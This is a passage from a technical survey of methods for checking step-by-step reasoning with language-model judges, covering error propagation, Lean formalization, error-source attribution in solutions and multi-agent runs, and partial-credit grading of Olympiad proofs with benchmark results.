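You and colleagues prove how many runs are enough. For m claims, the number of runs needed for every score to be within ε of its true average, with probability at least 1 − δ, is:

N ≥ log(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

Checking ten claims with a margin of 0.1 and 90% confidence takes 265 runs, although the program can reuse the checker's answer when the same claims recur. The guarantee covers only random sampling error. If the checker is confidently wrong about a step, more runs will not correct the mistake.

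The table compares ARES with two simpler methods, all run with GPT-4o-mini. The scores are F1 averaged over sound and unsound steps, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Whole solution at once | Each claim, with all earlier claims | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimTrees: artificial logic | 0.628 | 0.491 | 0.903 |
| CaptainCookRecipes: cooking steps | 0.530 | 0.428 | 0.633 |
| PRMBench: mathematics with planted errors | 0.643 | 0.596 | 0.640 |
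| DeltaBench: long model-written reasoning | 0.381 | 0.699 | 0.708 |

ClaimTrees was built to contain inherited errors. In one example, the solution gets from AZ to SG using a rule that doesn't exist, then correctly applies a real rule to get from SG to C6. Both simpler methods gave the second step full marks because SG already appeared in the solution. ARES had dropped SG, so it gave the step 0.

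On PRMBench and DeltaBench, ARES was at most slightly better than the best simpler method. You et al. explain that errors spread less in natural reasoning, and that the labels don't always record the spread when it happens. With a much smaller checker, ARES scored 0.636 on PRMBench, below the 0.675 of a whole-solution judge, because the checker approved too many steps.

ARES does make the last step's score more informative than it is under local validity, where the last step of version A gets full marks. You et al. had each method choose between an original PRMBench solution and its altered version using only the last step's score. ARES chose the original 66% of the time, compared with 24% for the method that sees all earlier claims. When they averaged the scores of all the steps instead, ARES chose the original 73% of the time and the other method 79%.

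### Rewriting and expanding proofs

When a proof leaves its premises unstated, a judge has no list of them to consult. Barkallah and colleagues' method, pseudo-formalization, rewrites the proof as blocks that state their premises. One graph records which blocks use the conclusions of others, and a second records which definitions and assumptions each block inherits from the section around it.

The judge checks one block at a time. It is given that block, any assumptions the block inherits, and the premises and conclusions of the blocks it relies on. The judge treats those blocks as correct, but it must check that the argument satisfies their premises before using them. In one solution to an Olympiad problem, an early proposition showed that a set can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma used this result as if it meant that all the nonzero elements had the same sign. With the two statements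 side by side, the judge caught the mismatch.

Short blocks also limit how much the judge has to read. If the conclusion, premises and argument of every block are at most L characters long, and blocks are nested at most D levels deep, the judge needs to read at most about L(L + D + 1) characters for one check, however long the proof is. This bound does not guarantee that the judge's verdict is right.

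Because the judge assumes that earlier blocks are correct, it can pass a block that rests on an error. Another prompt then compares the block reports with the original solution, discards trivial complaints and gives each original step a verdict. When the researchers limited this stage to matching reports with steps, the method did worse than a plain judge on Hard2Verify. A judge given the rewritten proof and asked for all the errors at once still beat the plain judge. The explicit structure seems useful in itself, but isolated checks need to be put back in context.

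The method also helped on research mathematics. Mathematicians had refereed 16 AI-written proofs and identified 24 errors. A single run with GPT-5.5 found 66% of them, compared with 54% for a plain judge, a difference of about three errors. About 77% of its objections were right, compared with 76% for the plain judge. On 100 research papers with mistakes that their authors later corrected, GPT-5.4 mini still missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs.

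*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* sets a stricter test. The judge must expand each step into a more detailed argument and sort everything it relies on into three groups:

- Γ contains definitions, assumptions and results from the proof itself.
- Σ contains substantial results from outside the proof.
- T contains routine facts and rules of logic.

A step with conclusion *a* is valid if *a* follows from Γ and Σ using only T. The judge marks the step "verified" only if every item in Σ has a proof or a precise source. It must confirm a "flawed" verdict before rejecting the proof. It also rejects the proof if five further attempts at the steps still marked "open" bring no progress.

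The test set had 21 research-level proofs, 11 valid and 10 invalid. The table gives averages over three trials. For an invalid proof, the judge also had to identify a faulty step.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.3 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 |
| Strict step-level checking | 8 | 10 |

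The strict method rejected all the invalid proofs but failed to verify three valid ones. The simpler method, which reads one sentence at a time, accepted one invalid proof and rejected two valid ones. Both got 18 proofs right, so they differ mainly in which mistakes they make. With so few proofs, even that difference could change in a larger test.

All three failures on valid proofs involved premises that experts leave unstated. One proof assumed that a certain kind of group is linear. Specialists take this for granted, but the general definition doesn't guarantee it. The other two inverted the diagonal entries of a matrix. The stated condition allows those entries to be zero, but in the matrices used in practice they aren't. A judge that requires every premise to appear somewhere will reject such proofs unless it is given the conventions.

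Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when given a simple prompt to find flaws or significant gaps. The paper suggests that Gemini may have seen discussions of these public problems during training. That is possible, but the paper doesn't establish it, so the test can't show that strict checking is better than a good prompt to a strong model.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Formal languages such as Lean make premises fully explicit. A Lean theorem states its assumptions, and its proof can use only those assumptions, a few basic axioms and results that Lean has already accepted. A program called the kernel checks every inference. The claim 12 × 15 = 170 would fail this check, so no later step could use it as an established fact.

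A writer could still prove in Lean that *if* the hall had 170 seats, the profit would be $540. That theorem captures what version A gets right. A step in ordinary prose that is wrong only because it inherits an error becomes a valid conditional statement once the faulty premise is stated as an assumption.

Lean can also trace everything a theorem depends on. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 of its files compiled and that the main theorems depend on only three standard axioms. Any unproved step they relied on would have added an extra axiom to that list.

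The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release, on four grounds:

- The formal statement is the right one.
- The code compiles.
- The code proves that statement.
- Several independent checkers accept the proof.

The first of these needs human judgment, because Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its writer intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false, because it doesn't account for Lean counting 0 as a natural number. Lean would never accept a proof of that statement, but it would accept a proof of a true statement weaker than the intended one.

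Statements also have dependencies. A Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, announced in October 2026, needs about 5,600 lines of definitions just to state the theorem. Anyone confirming that it is the intended theorem has to read the definitions.

Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that AI now lets mathematicians check their own papers this way. But many AI-written proofs still come without formal code. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an internal model. According to Xena, around 45% of them came with some Lean code, and the three that OpenAI later withdrew over a sign error had none.

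Even when a paper has Lean code, the code may not cover its main result. Xena counts 290 theorems in the release with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Until someone formalizes the rest, human readers and judges that work from ordinary prose will have to check it.

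## Separating the source of an error from its consequences

A judge that reads a solution in order and stops at the first step it rejects will identify that step as the error, even if the mistake happened earlier. If it rejects only the $540 in version A of the hall problem, step 1 is the source of the error and step 5 is its exposure, the point where the judge first detects an error.

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* uses an explanation of why a 10-year-old boy has diabetes as an example. The second step commits too early to an unsupported claim about the cause. The next two steps look plausible, and the fifth mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", although beta cells make insulin and furosemide is a diuretic. Graph of Verification, Fang and colleagues' block-by-block method, flagged the fifth step, while the benchmark's label is the second. The example isn't clear-cut,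 because nothing in the second step, as described, leads to the wrong drug name, so the fifth step may contain another native error.

### Checking a step from both sides

The paper's own method, Progression-aware Reasoning Origin (PRO), uses a prompted language model at every stage and needs no training:

1. The incoming check asks whether the problem and the accepted earlier steps support this step. If not, PRO rejects it.
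2. The outgoing check asks whether this step is a valid basis for the next one. The last step passes automatically.
3. If a step passes the incoming check but fails the outgoing one, the model splits it and the next step into smaller pieces and checks again.
4. The first step that still looks faulty is the exposure point. The model then reads the whole solution and proposes possible sources. PRO keeps up to five candidates, including the exposure point.
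5. The model rewrites each candidate, repeats the checks on the new version, and picks a source.

The paper supports this design with two theorems. Write I_i = 1 if step i passes the incoming check and O_i = 1 if it passes the outgoing check. Then, before any finer inspection:

forward rejection = the smallest i with I_i = 0

exposure = the smallest i with I_i = 0 or O_i = 0

Exposure can't come later than forward rejection, because exposure is the minimum of a larger set, but this doesn't show that the earlier step is wrong. To prove that exposure can come strictly earlier, the paper uses a solution in which every step passes the incoming check and one step fails the outgoing check. If the incoming check is perfect, every step in that solution follows from the problem and from sound earlier steps, so the solution contains no error.

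This happens in the correct hall solution, where step 3 gives the ticket income, step 4 gives the cost of hire, and no arrow connects them. If applied strictly, the outgoing check fails at step 3, although nothing is wrong. More generally, if the incoming check is perfect, every step before the first rejection is sound, so any earlier exposure flags a sound step. The outgoing check can help only when the incoming check accepts a wrong step. That may happen because the judge overlooks a mistake, or because "support" means only that a step is plausible, as when a diagnosis fits the symptoms so far but is wrong.

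The other theorem is that no rule based only on incoming checks can always find the exposure point. This follows almost directly from the definition of the exposure point, which includes outgoing checks. The theorem doesn't show that finding the first error requires outgoing checks, and the paper acknowledges that neither theorem identifies the error's source.

Finer inspection might clear the false alarm at step 3. The pieces would be 140 × $8 = $1,120, 6 × $50 = $300 and $300 + $200 = $500. All three pass if the model checks whether each piece is right, but if it checks whether each piece leads to the next, the break between the income and the hire charges remains. The paper describes this stage as testing whether "the local progression still fails", which is closer to the second check. A more direct fix would compare each step with the steps that use it, but that requires a dependency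 graph.

### What PRO gains

The researchers tested PRO on the 400 grade-school solutions in ProcessBench and on 450 medical explanations, half of which contained a planted error. The table compares its F1 with that of Graph of Verification, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

| Model | Grade-school: Graph of Verification | Grade-school: PRO | Medical: Graph of Verification | Medical: PRO |
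|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.3 | 79.1 | 41.2 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.1 | 83.2 | 42.5 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.8 | 87.4 | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.1 | 80.1 | 21.8 | 41.3 |

PRO also beat PARC and whole-solution judging with all four models, but its lead over Graph of Verification on the grade-school problems was negligible. With Qwen2.5-72B, it located the error in 12 more flawed solutions but rejected 13 more correct ones. Its medical gains were larger, but it also rejected more sound explanations, including just over half of them with DeepSeek-V3.2.

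A third test used Fang and colleagues' number-triangle task, in which each sum depends on two neighbouring numbers in the row above. Graph of Verification scored 99.4 and PRO 98.4 with two starting numbers, but 46.6 and 56.5 with eight. The researchers take PRO's growing lead as a sign that it helps when errors carry through more steps. But a wrong sum can always be detected from its two inputs, so PRO must be compensating for a judge that makes more mistakes on longer calculations, not finding errors that were undetectable at the source.

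The researchers also removed parts of PRO, using Qwen2.5-32B on the grade-school problems. The last column follows from the paper's F1 scores.

| Outgoing check | Finer inspection | Comparison of candidates | First error located | Correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 56% | 88% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 59% | 84% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 51% | 89% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 45% | 81% |
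| Yes | Yes | Yes | 68% | 94% |

PRO did worse at locating errors when only finer inspection was removed than when all three parts were. Adding finer inspection cut false alarms from 11% to 6%, as one would expect if it clears harmless breaks like the one between steps 3 and 4.

The table is weak evidence for any single part of PRO, though. According to the paper's algorithm, PRO compares candidates only after it has found a fault, and it then always names some step as faulty. Adding the comparison therefore can't change how many correct solutions pass, yet the share rises from 81% to 94%, so the versions must have differed in some other way. And with this model, the complete method only matched Graph of Verification, which has no outgoing check.

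### Later steps as evidence and as a source of bias

PRO uses later steps as evidence to find the step that best explains a later failure. That step sometimes stands out only in light of the later text. Do and colleagues want to know whether a step was justified when the writer wrote it, so they hide the later steps to keep hindsight from influencing the verdict.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which one of a team of travel-planning agents recorded nightly lodging prices as totals for two nights. Later checks corrected a separate mistake in the food budget but not the lodging total. Annotators traced the lodging error to step 73 using the finished itinerary and the rule that prices are per night. The paper notes that the source of an error may not be recognizable when it occurs, so a judge that can find it afterwards might not have been able to warn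 of it at the time.

A judge could use hindsight only to choose which steps to recheck. It would first record a verdict on each step without seeing what follows, then read the rest and list the steps worth rechecking, and finally check those steps against their premises with the later text hidden again. PRO does only the first part. Its incoming check ignores later steps, but its final choice of source draws on the whole solution. Hindsight could worsen judges' tendency to blame steps that are too early, especially because the outgoing check can move the exposure point earlier but never later.

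### Replacing the suspected step

PRO's rewriting test doesn't regenerate the steps after the one it rewrites. In version A, changing step 1 to 12 × 15 = 180 makes it correct, but the next line still reads 170 − 40 = 130, so the repaired step fails the outgoing check. Step 5 already follows from its premises, and a rewritten version that still gives $540 would pass both checks. On its own, the test favours a step that inherited the error over the step that caused it. The final ranking also depends on the order of the candidates, so it may correct this.

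A better test replaces the suspected step, regenerates everything after it, and checks the final answer. The hall solution should end at $620 if 180 is put into step 1, but also if "140 seats for sale" is put into step 2 or "$1,120" into step 3. A successful replacement therefore shows only that the wrong answer depended on that step. To find the source, the test can either pick the earliest step whose replacement works or require the replacement to follow from the steps before it. Under the second rule, a valid step 2 after "170 seats" still gives 130, so only step 1 qualifies.

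If steps 1 and 4 both contained native errors, correcting one and leaving the other in place wouldn't fix the answer, and neither rule would find a single source. Correcting step 1 and regenerating the later steps might fix it, but only if the model happened to get step 4 right the second time.

In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of intervention on a large scale, though to train a model rather than to test a judge. They used 334 competition problems that a small Qwen model had failed in all 128 attempts. The same model compared one of its failed solutions with a reference solution, identified the first wrong step and wrote a replacement. It then continued from several starting points.

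| The model continued from | Continuations with the right answer | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.098% | 40 |
| The steps before the suspected error | 0.073% | 31 |
| The same steps plus the original wrong step | 0.071% | 29 |
| The same steps plus a replacement | 1.56% | 80 |
| The same steps plus a replacement written without the reference solution | 0.17% | 47 |

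(The paper gives 32 continuations per problem, but 29 solved problems would then mean a success rate of at least 0.27%. The lower rates fit about 128.)

In the second row, which serves as a control, a fresh attempt from just before the suspected error did no better than continuing from the error, so regeneration alone doesn't explain the improvement. However, most of the improvement disappeared when the model had no reference solution to consult. Yang and colleagues discarded replacements that contained the final answer, but a replacement could still supply a key idea, which might help even if the original step was sound. To test whether the model had found the source of the error, they would also need to insert equally helpful steps at other points. Failure after a replacement doesn't show that the original step was sound either, since more than 98% of continuations failed even with a replacement.

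They replaced only the first error because later ones are often its consequences and may not recur. Finding that error can require reading many steps, since Gemini 2.5 Pro placed more than 60% of first errors after the 50th step. After training on the replacements and then with ordinary reinforcement learning, the model gained nearly 14 percentage points on 40 Olympiad-level problems.

### Finding the step that caused an agent's failure

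The same problem arises with agents, whose records mix reasoning with tool calls, messages and results. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction alone would have turned failure into success. Its benchmark, Who&When, has 184 records of failed runs by teams of agents, each labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive step.

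Simple judges do poorly at finding the decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that GPT-4o found it in 17.2% of the 58 hand-crafted records. Always choosing the last step would have been right in 12.1%, or three fewer records. On the 126 algorithm-generated records, GPT-4o reached 30.2%, compared with 15.9% for always choosing the first step.

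*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model map the dependencies between steps before it looks for the source of an error. The model lists suspicious steps, traces where each one's information came from and which later steps used it, and then judges which correction would have made the run succeed. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent used it at step 16 to compare two lists, and the answer at step 19 was that the lists had five films in common, when they had six. The source of the error was step 16, because the table from step 12 contained the missing film and step 19 only repeated the count.

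The table shows how often the best method found the exact step on three benchmarks. The first two rows give results with GLM-5.2, and the last gives results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Benchmark | Errors | Average steps | Judge reads the record in one prompt | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro (300 text records) | Planted | 7.5 in the full benchmark | 69.7% | 80.3% (DeFA) |
| Who&When | Natural | 22.2 | 17.9% | 52.7% (DeFA) |
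| LongRCA Bench | Natural | 156.3 | 7.6% | 24.1% (RCTA) |

Other recent methods get similar results on Who&When. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 50.0%. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 55.2% on the algorithm-generated records but only 29.3% on the hand-crafted ones, or about 47% overall.

Scores on Who&When Pro are probably high largely because its records are short and its errors are planted. Some of its runs come from ALFAgent, and Xu and Gao's classifier could identify planted errors in ALFAgent's runs from the wording of single steps. Long records of natural failures are much harder. On Who&When, DeFA's accuracy fell to 17.2% for records of 33 to 130 steps.

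DeFA also provides some of the best evidence that dependencies help a judge find the source of an error. Deng and colleagues kept the same candidate steps but removed the links between them, along with the explanations of those links, before the final decision. Accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%, though part of that drop could come from losing the explanations rather than the links. The true source was among the candidates in 83.2% of the records, so even the full method often chose the wrong candidate when the right one was available.

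However, methods that trace dependencies can still do poorly. On LongRCA Bench, a dependency-tracing method called FALAT came last of six, at 2.8%. It did better with stronger models, reaching 18.0% with Kimi K3 on a 200-record subset, compared with 11.0% for a single prompt. The best method, RCTA, retrieves suspicious steps and compares them with any earlier instruction from another agent, to check whether the instruction already contained the error. It reached 31.5% with Kimi K3 on the same subset.

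People also find it hard to identify the source of an error. When two annotators independently read the same LongRCA record, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. Experts later settled the disagreements, so automated judges can still score above 40.3%. But the low agreement suggests that some failures have several defensible sources. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues the same and proposes a benchmark that accepts more than one perspective.

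Judges also settle on a plausible cause before reading enough. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, repeatedly told a judge to challenge its diagnosis and look for evidence it hadn't examined. On 50 very long records, this raised Claude Opus 4.8's F1 for identifying the type of cause from 0.471 to 0.608, but F1 rose only to 0.479 when they just asked it to reconsider. On short records, where the judge had already seen most of the evidence, the extra rounds often changed right answers to wrong ones.

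### Running the correction instead of imagining it

A decisive error is defined by what would have happened if it had been corrected, but most judges estimate this from the record without making the correction. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading alone can't distinguish a cause from something that accompanies a failure. They propose restoring the agent's situation at the suspected step, changing only that part of its history, and letting it continue.

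Some recent work does run such experiments. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples a step, reruns the agent and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes, although its validation uses only synthetic cases. *Who&When Pro* instead replays part of a successful run exactly and then inserts one error. This method produced 12,326 failures with known error locations.

Restoring an agent is harder than restarting a written solution, where the model needs only the text so far. If an agent deletes a file by mistake, rewriting that decision won't bring the file back. Even a copy that seems perfect can behave differently from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 situations in a test environment where tools failed at random, then let a fixed program continue from each. Restored copies always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 situations when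 tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copies had left out the random number generator's position in its sequence. Once they restored that too, every copy matched the original. The final grades were the same throughout, so checking only the outcomes would have missed the problem.

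## Partial credit when one mistake spoils later steps

After finding where an error starts, a marker still has to decide how many marks to deduct for it. Markers use two main rules, which can give the same solution very different totals.

### Two marking rules

Under "error carried forward", also called follow-through, the grader deducts marks only for the step that contains the mistake. Later steps keep their marks if they follow correctly from the wrong result. Under a cascading deduction, the grader also removes the marks for every step that depends on the mistaken one.

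Suppose each step of the hall problem is worth one mark. Version A, where the only native error is in step 1, scores as follows.

| Step of version A | Error carried forward | Cascading deduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 12 × 15 = 170 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. 170 − 40 = 130 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. 130 × $8 = $1,040 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. 6 × $50 + $200 = $500 | 1 | 1 |
| 5. $1,040 − $500 = $540 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 1 |

Step 4 keeps its mark under both rules because it doesn't use the seat count. The totals match the two extremes of Chen and colleagues' formula, which reduces credit for work according to how closely it depends on an error.

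Both rules require the marker to track which steps depend on which. Carrying the error forward means checking step 2 against the writer's own 170 instead of the answer key, and applying a cascading deduction means working out which later steps use the 170. A marker who only compared each line with the key would also give version A one mark, but would give version B 4 out of 5. Version B gets 3 under error carried forward, because it has two native errors, and 1 under a cascading deduction.

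Error carried forward suits calculations in which each step tests a separate skill. Correctly multiplying 130 by $8 shows the same skill as correctly multiplying 140 by $8. The method is less justified when the mistake makes the remaining work easier. If a writer decided that the hall had 40 seats, for example, there would be none left to sell, and step 3 would test nothing.

Cascading deductions suit proofs because the later steps are there to establish the conclusion, and a sound argument about the wrong object does not prove the theorem. For tasks between the two cases, the choice depends on what the marks are meant to reward, so a judge needs to be told which rule applies.

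### Olympiad proofs with planted errors

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a test for automated judges in which one error can lose marks on several items. They made 48 solutions by altering correct ones for the six problems of USAMO 2025, the US mathematical olympiad. For each solution, they picked a target grade from 0 to 7 and planted errors that should bring it down to that grade under the marking scheme. They penalized errors in fundamental parts of a proof more heavily, because a gap there usually loses marks on other items too. Of the 71 planted errors, 27 were logical gaps, 18 were misapplied theorems and only 8 were calculation errors.

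Two experts graded every solution separately and then agreed on a final grade. The judges graded the solutions with only the problem in one condition, and with a reference solution and the marking scheme as well in the other.

The main measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa. Like Cohen's kappa, it corrects for chance agreement, but it also counts large disagreements much more heavily than small ones:

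weighted kappa = 1 − D_observed / D_chance

Here D_observed is the average squared gap between two markers' grades, and D_chance is what that average would be if each marker had given out their own grades in random order. Because the gaps are squared, a gap of three marks counts nine times as much as a gap of one. If the average squared gap is 2 and random grading would make it 8, kappa is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

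The two experts agreed with a kappa of 0.76. When given the reference solution and marking scheme, every judge stayed below 0.70, the minimum for automated scoring that Ospanov and colleagues take from educational testing. Without these materials, the best judge reached 0.53. The gap between judges and experts is wider in marks than in kappa. The typical difference between the experts (root mean square) was 1.09 marks, while the judges typically differed from the agreed grade by 2 marks or more. The newest judges dated from April 2026, and stronger models released since may do better.

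The marking scheme also changed the direction of the errors. Across 14 judges, the average grade was 1.48 marks too high with the scheme and 0.51 too low without it. (The paper's discussion of these figures reverses the signs, which contradicts its own definition and tables.)

Three judges agreed less with the experts when they had the marking scheme. Kappa fell from 0.37 to 0.28 for Kimi-K2.5, from 0.46 to 0.42 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.18 to 0.08 for Qwen3-8B. For one solution that the experts graded 0, Kimi-K2.5 gave an average of 0.69 without the scheme and full marks on all 16 attempts with it. A plausible explanation is that a marking scheme lists the key steps of a correct proof, and a flawed solution made from a correct proof still contains most of them.

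### Adding up items on a broken foundation

The study's appendix includes a problem about sharing out cupcakes arranged in a circle. The proof needs to match people with groups of neighbouring cupcakes, but the flawed solution, which the experts scored 0, matched them with individual cupcakes. It then applied Hall's theorem, which gives the conditions for matching everyone with a different item, and reduced the problem to a smaller one.

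Gemini 3 Pro deducted marks for the faulty definition but gave full marks for both later items. Its grade averaged 5.25 over 16 attempts. In one explanation it identified the "initial setup error" but still treated the later step as handling the groups correctly. Ospanov and colleagues found no evidence in the solution that the writer had later corrected the definition.

When grading a solution to the same problem, GPT-5 mini wrote that the use of Hall's theorem relied on the faulty definition, but still gave that step partial credit. The model gave the solution an average grade of 5.62 with the marking scheme and 0.75 without it, while the expert grade was 0.

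So both judges identified the earlier failure, and GPT-5 mini even described the dependency, but neither let it affect the marks for later items. That may be partly because the prompt's general instructions ask for points and a reason for each item of the scheme but give no rule for an item that depends on an earlier failure. These cases show that judges don't reliably apply cascading deductions by default, but not what the same judges would do with an explicit rule.

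The paper attributes this kind of marking to small models and argues that larger ones take into account how an error affects the other items. Gemini 3 Pro's handling of the cupcake problem is a counterexample, but it's hard to tell from a few selected cases how common such lapses are among strong judges.

Experts and Gemini 3 Pro disagreed in a different way over a solution to a problem about sums of binomial coefficients. The solution contained an off-by-one error where it renumbered the terms. The experts gave it 5, while Gemini 3 Pro gave it 7 on all 16 attempts, noticing the error in one of them but dismissing it as a transcription slip. A transcription slip would not affect later steps, but if the writer went on to use the wrong terms, the induction would have a gap. The marks for the later steps therefore depended on how serious the judge thought the error was.

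Majority voting doesn't fix either problem. Gemini 3 Pro's 16 attempts agreed with each other on 38 of the 48 solutions, so voting mostly reproduces the same mistakes.

### Arguing for every possible grade

Ospanov and colleagues propose a method called MABGrader, which makes the judge consider grades it wouldn't have chosen. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem about choosing repeatedly between options whose payoffs are unknown. The method has three stages:

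1. A model writes the best case it can for each grade from 0 to 7.
2. The same model, now acting as a referee, reads one of these cases and rates its fairness from 1 to 5. The program rescales the rating to run from 0 to 1.
3. The program decides which grade's case the referee should rate next, and repeats this for 16 rounds.

In each round, it picks the grade with the highest value of:

average rating so far + c × √(2 ln t / N)

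Here t is the round number and N is how many times the referee has rated that grade. The first part favours grades that have done well, and the second favours grades with few ratings. A larger c means more exploration, and the main experiments use c = 0.25.

The argument for giving the cupcake solution 0 was that applying a valid theorem to a broken graph earns no credit. The argument for 6 depended on the claim that the writer had fixed the definition without saying so. The referee preferred the argument for 0, and MABGrader returned that score.

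The table compares the method with a majority vote of 16 ordinary attempts. A positive average error means that the judge was too generous.

| Judge | Kappa, vote | Kappa, MABGrader | Average error, vote | Average error, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | 0.66 | −0.62 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | 0.63 | +1.38 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | 0.57 | +1.81 | −0.98 |
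| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.35 | +2.15 | +0.20 |

The gains are large for two judges and negligible for the one that was already best. A different prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's vote to 0.41, which would explain some of its improvement. Kimi-K2.5's average error almost disappeared, but its kappa is still low, so it must be giving some solutions far too much credit and others far too little.

Most of the benefit seems to come from arguing for each grade and rating the arguments several times. When Qwen3.5-27B rated each argument once and picked the best, its kappa was 0.40. Rating each argument five times, for a total of 40 ratings, raised kappa to 0.56. The full method reached 0.57 with 16 ratings, so the bandit formula mainly saves computation.

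MABGrader also gave the right grade of 5 for the off-by-one error, but only by breaking a tie. The referee gave top ratings to both the case for 5 and the case for 7, and the appendix says that ties go to the lower grade. (The main text describes random tie-breaking.) Choosing the lower grade helps on a benchmark where most judges are too generous, but it would make grading less accurate where they are already too harsh. The researchers also chose c using the same 48 solutions, although kappa varied only between 0.61 and 0.66 across the values they tried.

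They also trained Qwen3.5-9B on 200 examples with known target grades, made by having Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors in solutions from four competitions. Training raised the model's kappa on the original 48 solutions from 0.02 to 0.35. However, the training set included other solutions to the same six problems, and without those kappa was 0.23.

### Taking marks off twice

Judges can also be too harsh about a single mistake. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts grade 435 proofs that three models wrote for 145 competition problems. The errors in this dataset, ProofBench, were made by the models rather than planted, and the grades again run from 0 to 7.

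ProofGrader, an automated judge, uses OpenAI's o3 with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and combines five separate gradings, typically by taking the median. Its marks differed from the experts' by 0.93 on average, and were within one mark of theirs on 77.7% of the proofs. Two experts independently graded 41% of the proofs, and were within one mark of each other on 87.5% of those. A single run of o3 came within one mark of the experts 76.5% of the time when given both the reference solution and the marking scheme, and 49.5% of the time when given neither.

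By these figures, ProofGrader's grades are fairly close to the experts'. The figures may slightly overstate how close, because the experts could consult an AI-generated judgment before settling on a grade and used the same AI-written marking schemes as ProofGrader.

ProofGrader scored 10.8% of the proofs more than one mark too high and 12.2% more than one mark too low. Ma and colleagues read 50 of the proofs with large disagreements to find out why. In some, the judge had penalized one flaw twice.

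A marking scheme of this kind lists both checkpoints that earn marks and deductions for mistakes. Suppose a proof marked out of 7 is perfect except for a flawed lemma worth two marks. Withholding those marks gives a score of 5. If the scheme also lists a two-mark deduction for a flawed lemma, a judge that applies both will give 3. One of the study's schemes avoids this double penalty by capping the total at 5 when the lemma is flawed, the same score that withholding the marks gives. ProofGrader's instructions include a warning against awarding marks twice for the same gap, but none against deducting them twice.

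Double penalties differ from a cascading deduction, which can take marks from many items but only once from each. They could reduce the score of a solution with substantial progress to 0. Ma and colleagues give the example of a solution by DeepSeek-R1 that analysed several cases correctly but ended with an expression that contradicted its earlier reasoning.

ProofGrader also counted abandoned attempts against valid proofs. On another problem, DeepSeek-R1 wrote down incorrect equations, started again and reached a correct classification. The human markers graded the final argument, while ProofGrader also penalized the false start. Such penalties could take a correct proof almost to 0. Neither marking rule would allow them, because no arrow leads from the discarded work to the final proof. This could be a frequent problem for judges of long model-written solutions, where Lee and colleagues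 found that most wrong steps had no connection to the answer. One remedy is to tell the judge not to lower the grade of a correct proof because of earlier discarded work, as another olympiad grading prompt reproduced by Ospanov and colleagues does.

The judge also overestimated how far some errors spread and underestimated others. After o3 mislabelled a point in a geometry proof, ProofGrader treated all the later angle relations as unjustified, though the overall approach was sound. In an inequality proof, DeepSeek-R1 falsely claimed that a certain function is never negative, which ruins the argument. Ma and colleagues cite this proof as one where ProofGrader can mistake a fatal error for a missing justification. Grading was especially unstable in geometry because its proofs often have long chains of dependent steps. ProofGrader's average error was close to zero, but these opposite errors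 largely cancel out, so a low average error is no evidence that a judge handles dependencies well.

The low scores on the planted errors may understate how well judges handle natural ones. When Ospanov and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-27B without its extended reasoning, its kappa was 0.36 on their own set of solutions, where the errors were planted, and 0.80 on ProofBench. The planted errors are probably unusually hard to spot for a judge that compares a solution with the reference proof, because they sit inside text adapted from that proof. Natural failures are often more obvious. ProofGrader's average error fell to 0.43 marks on proofs by two weaker models, where at least 70% of the proofs deserved 0.

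### When judges carry errors forward and experts don't

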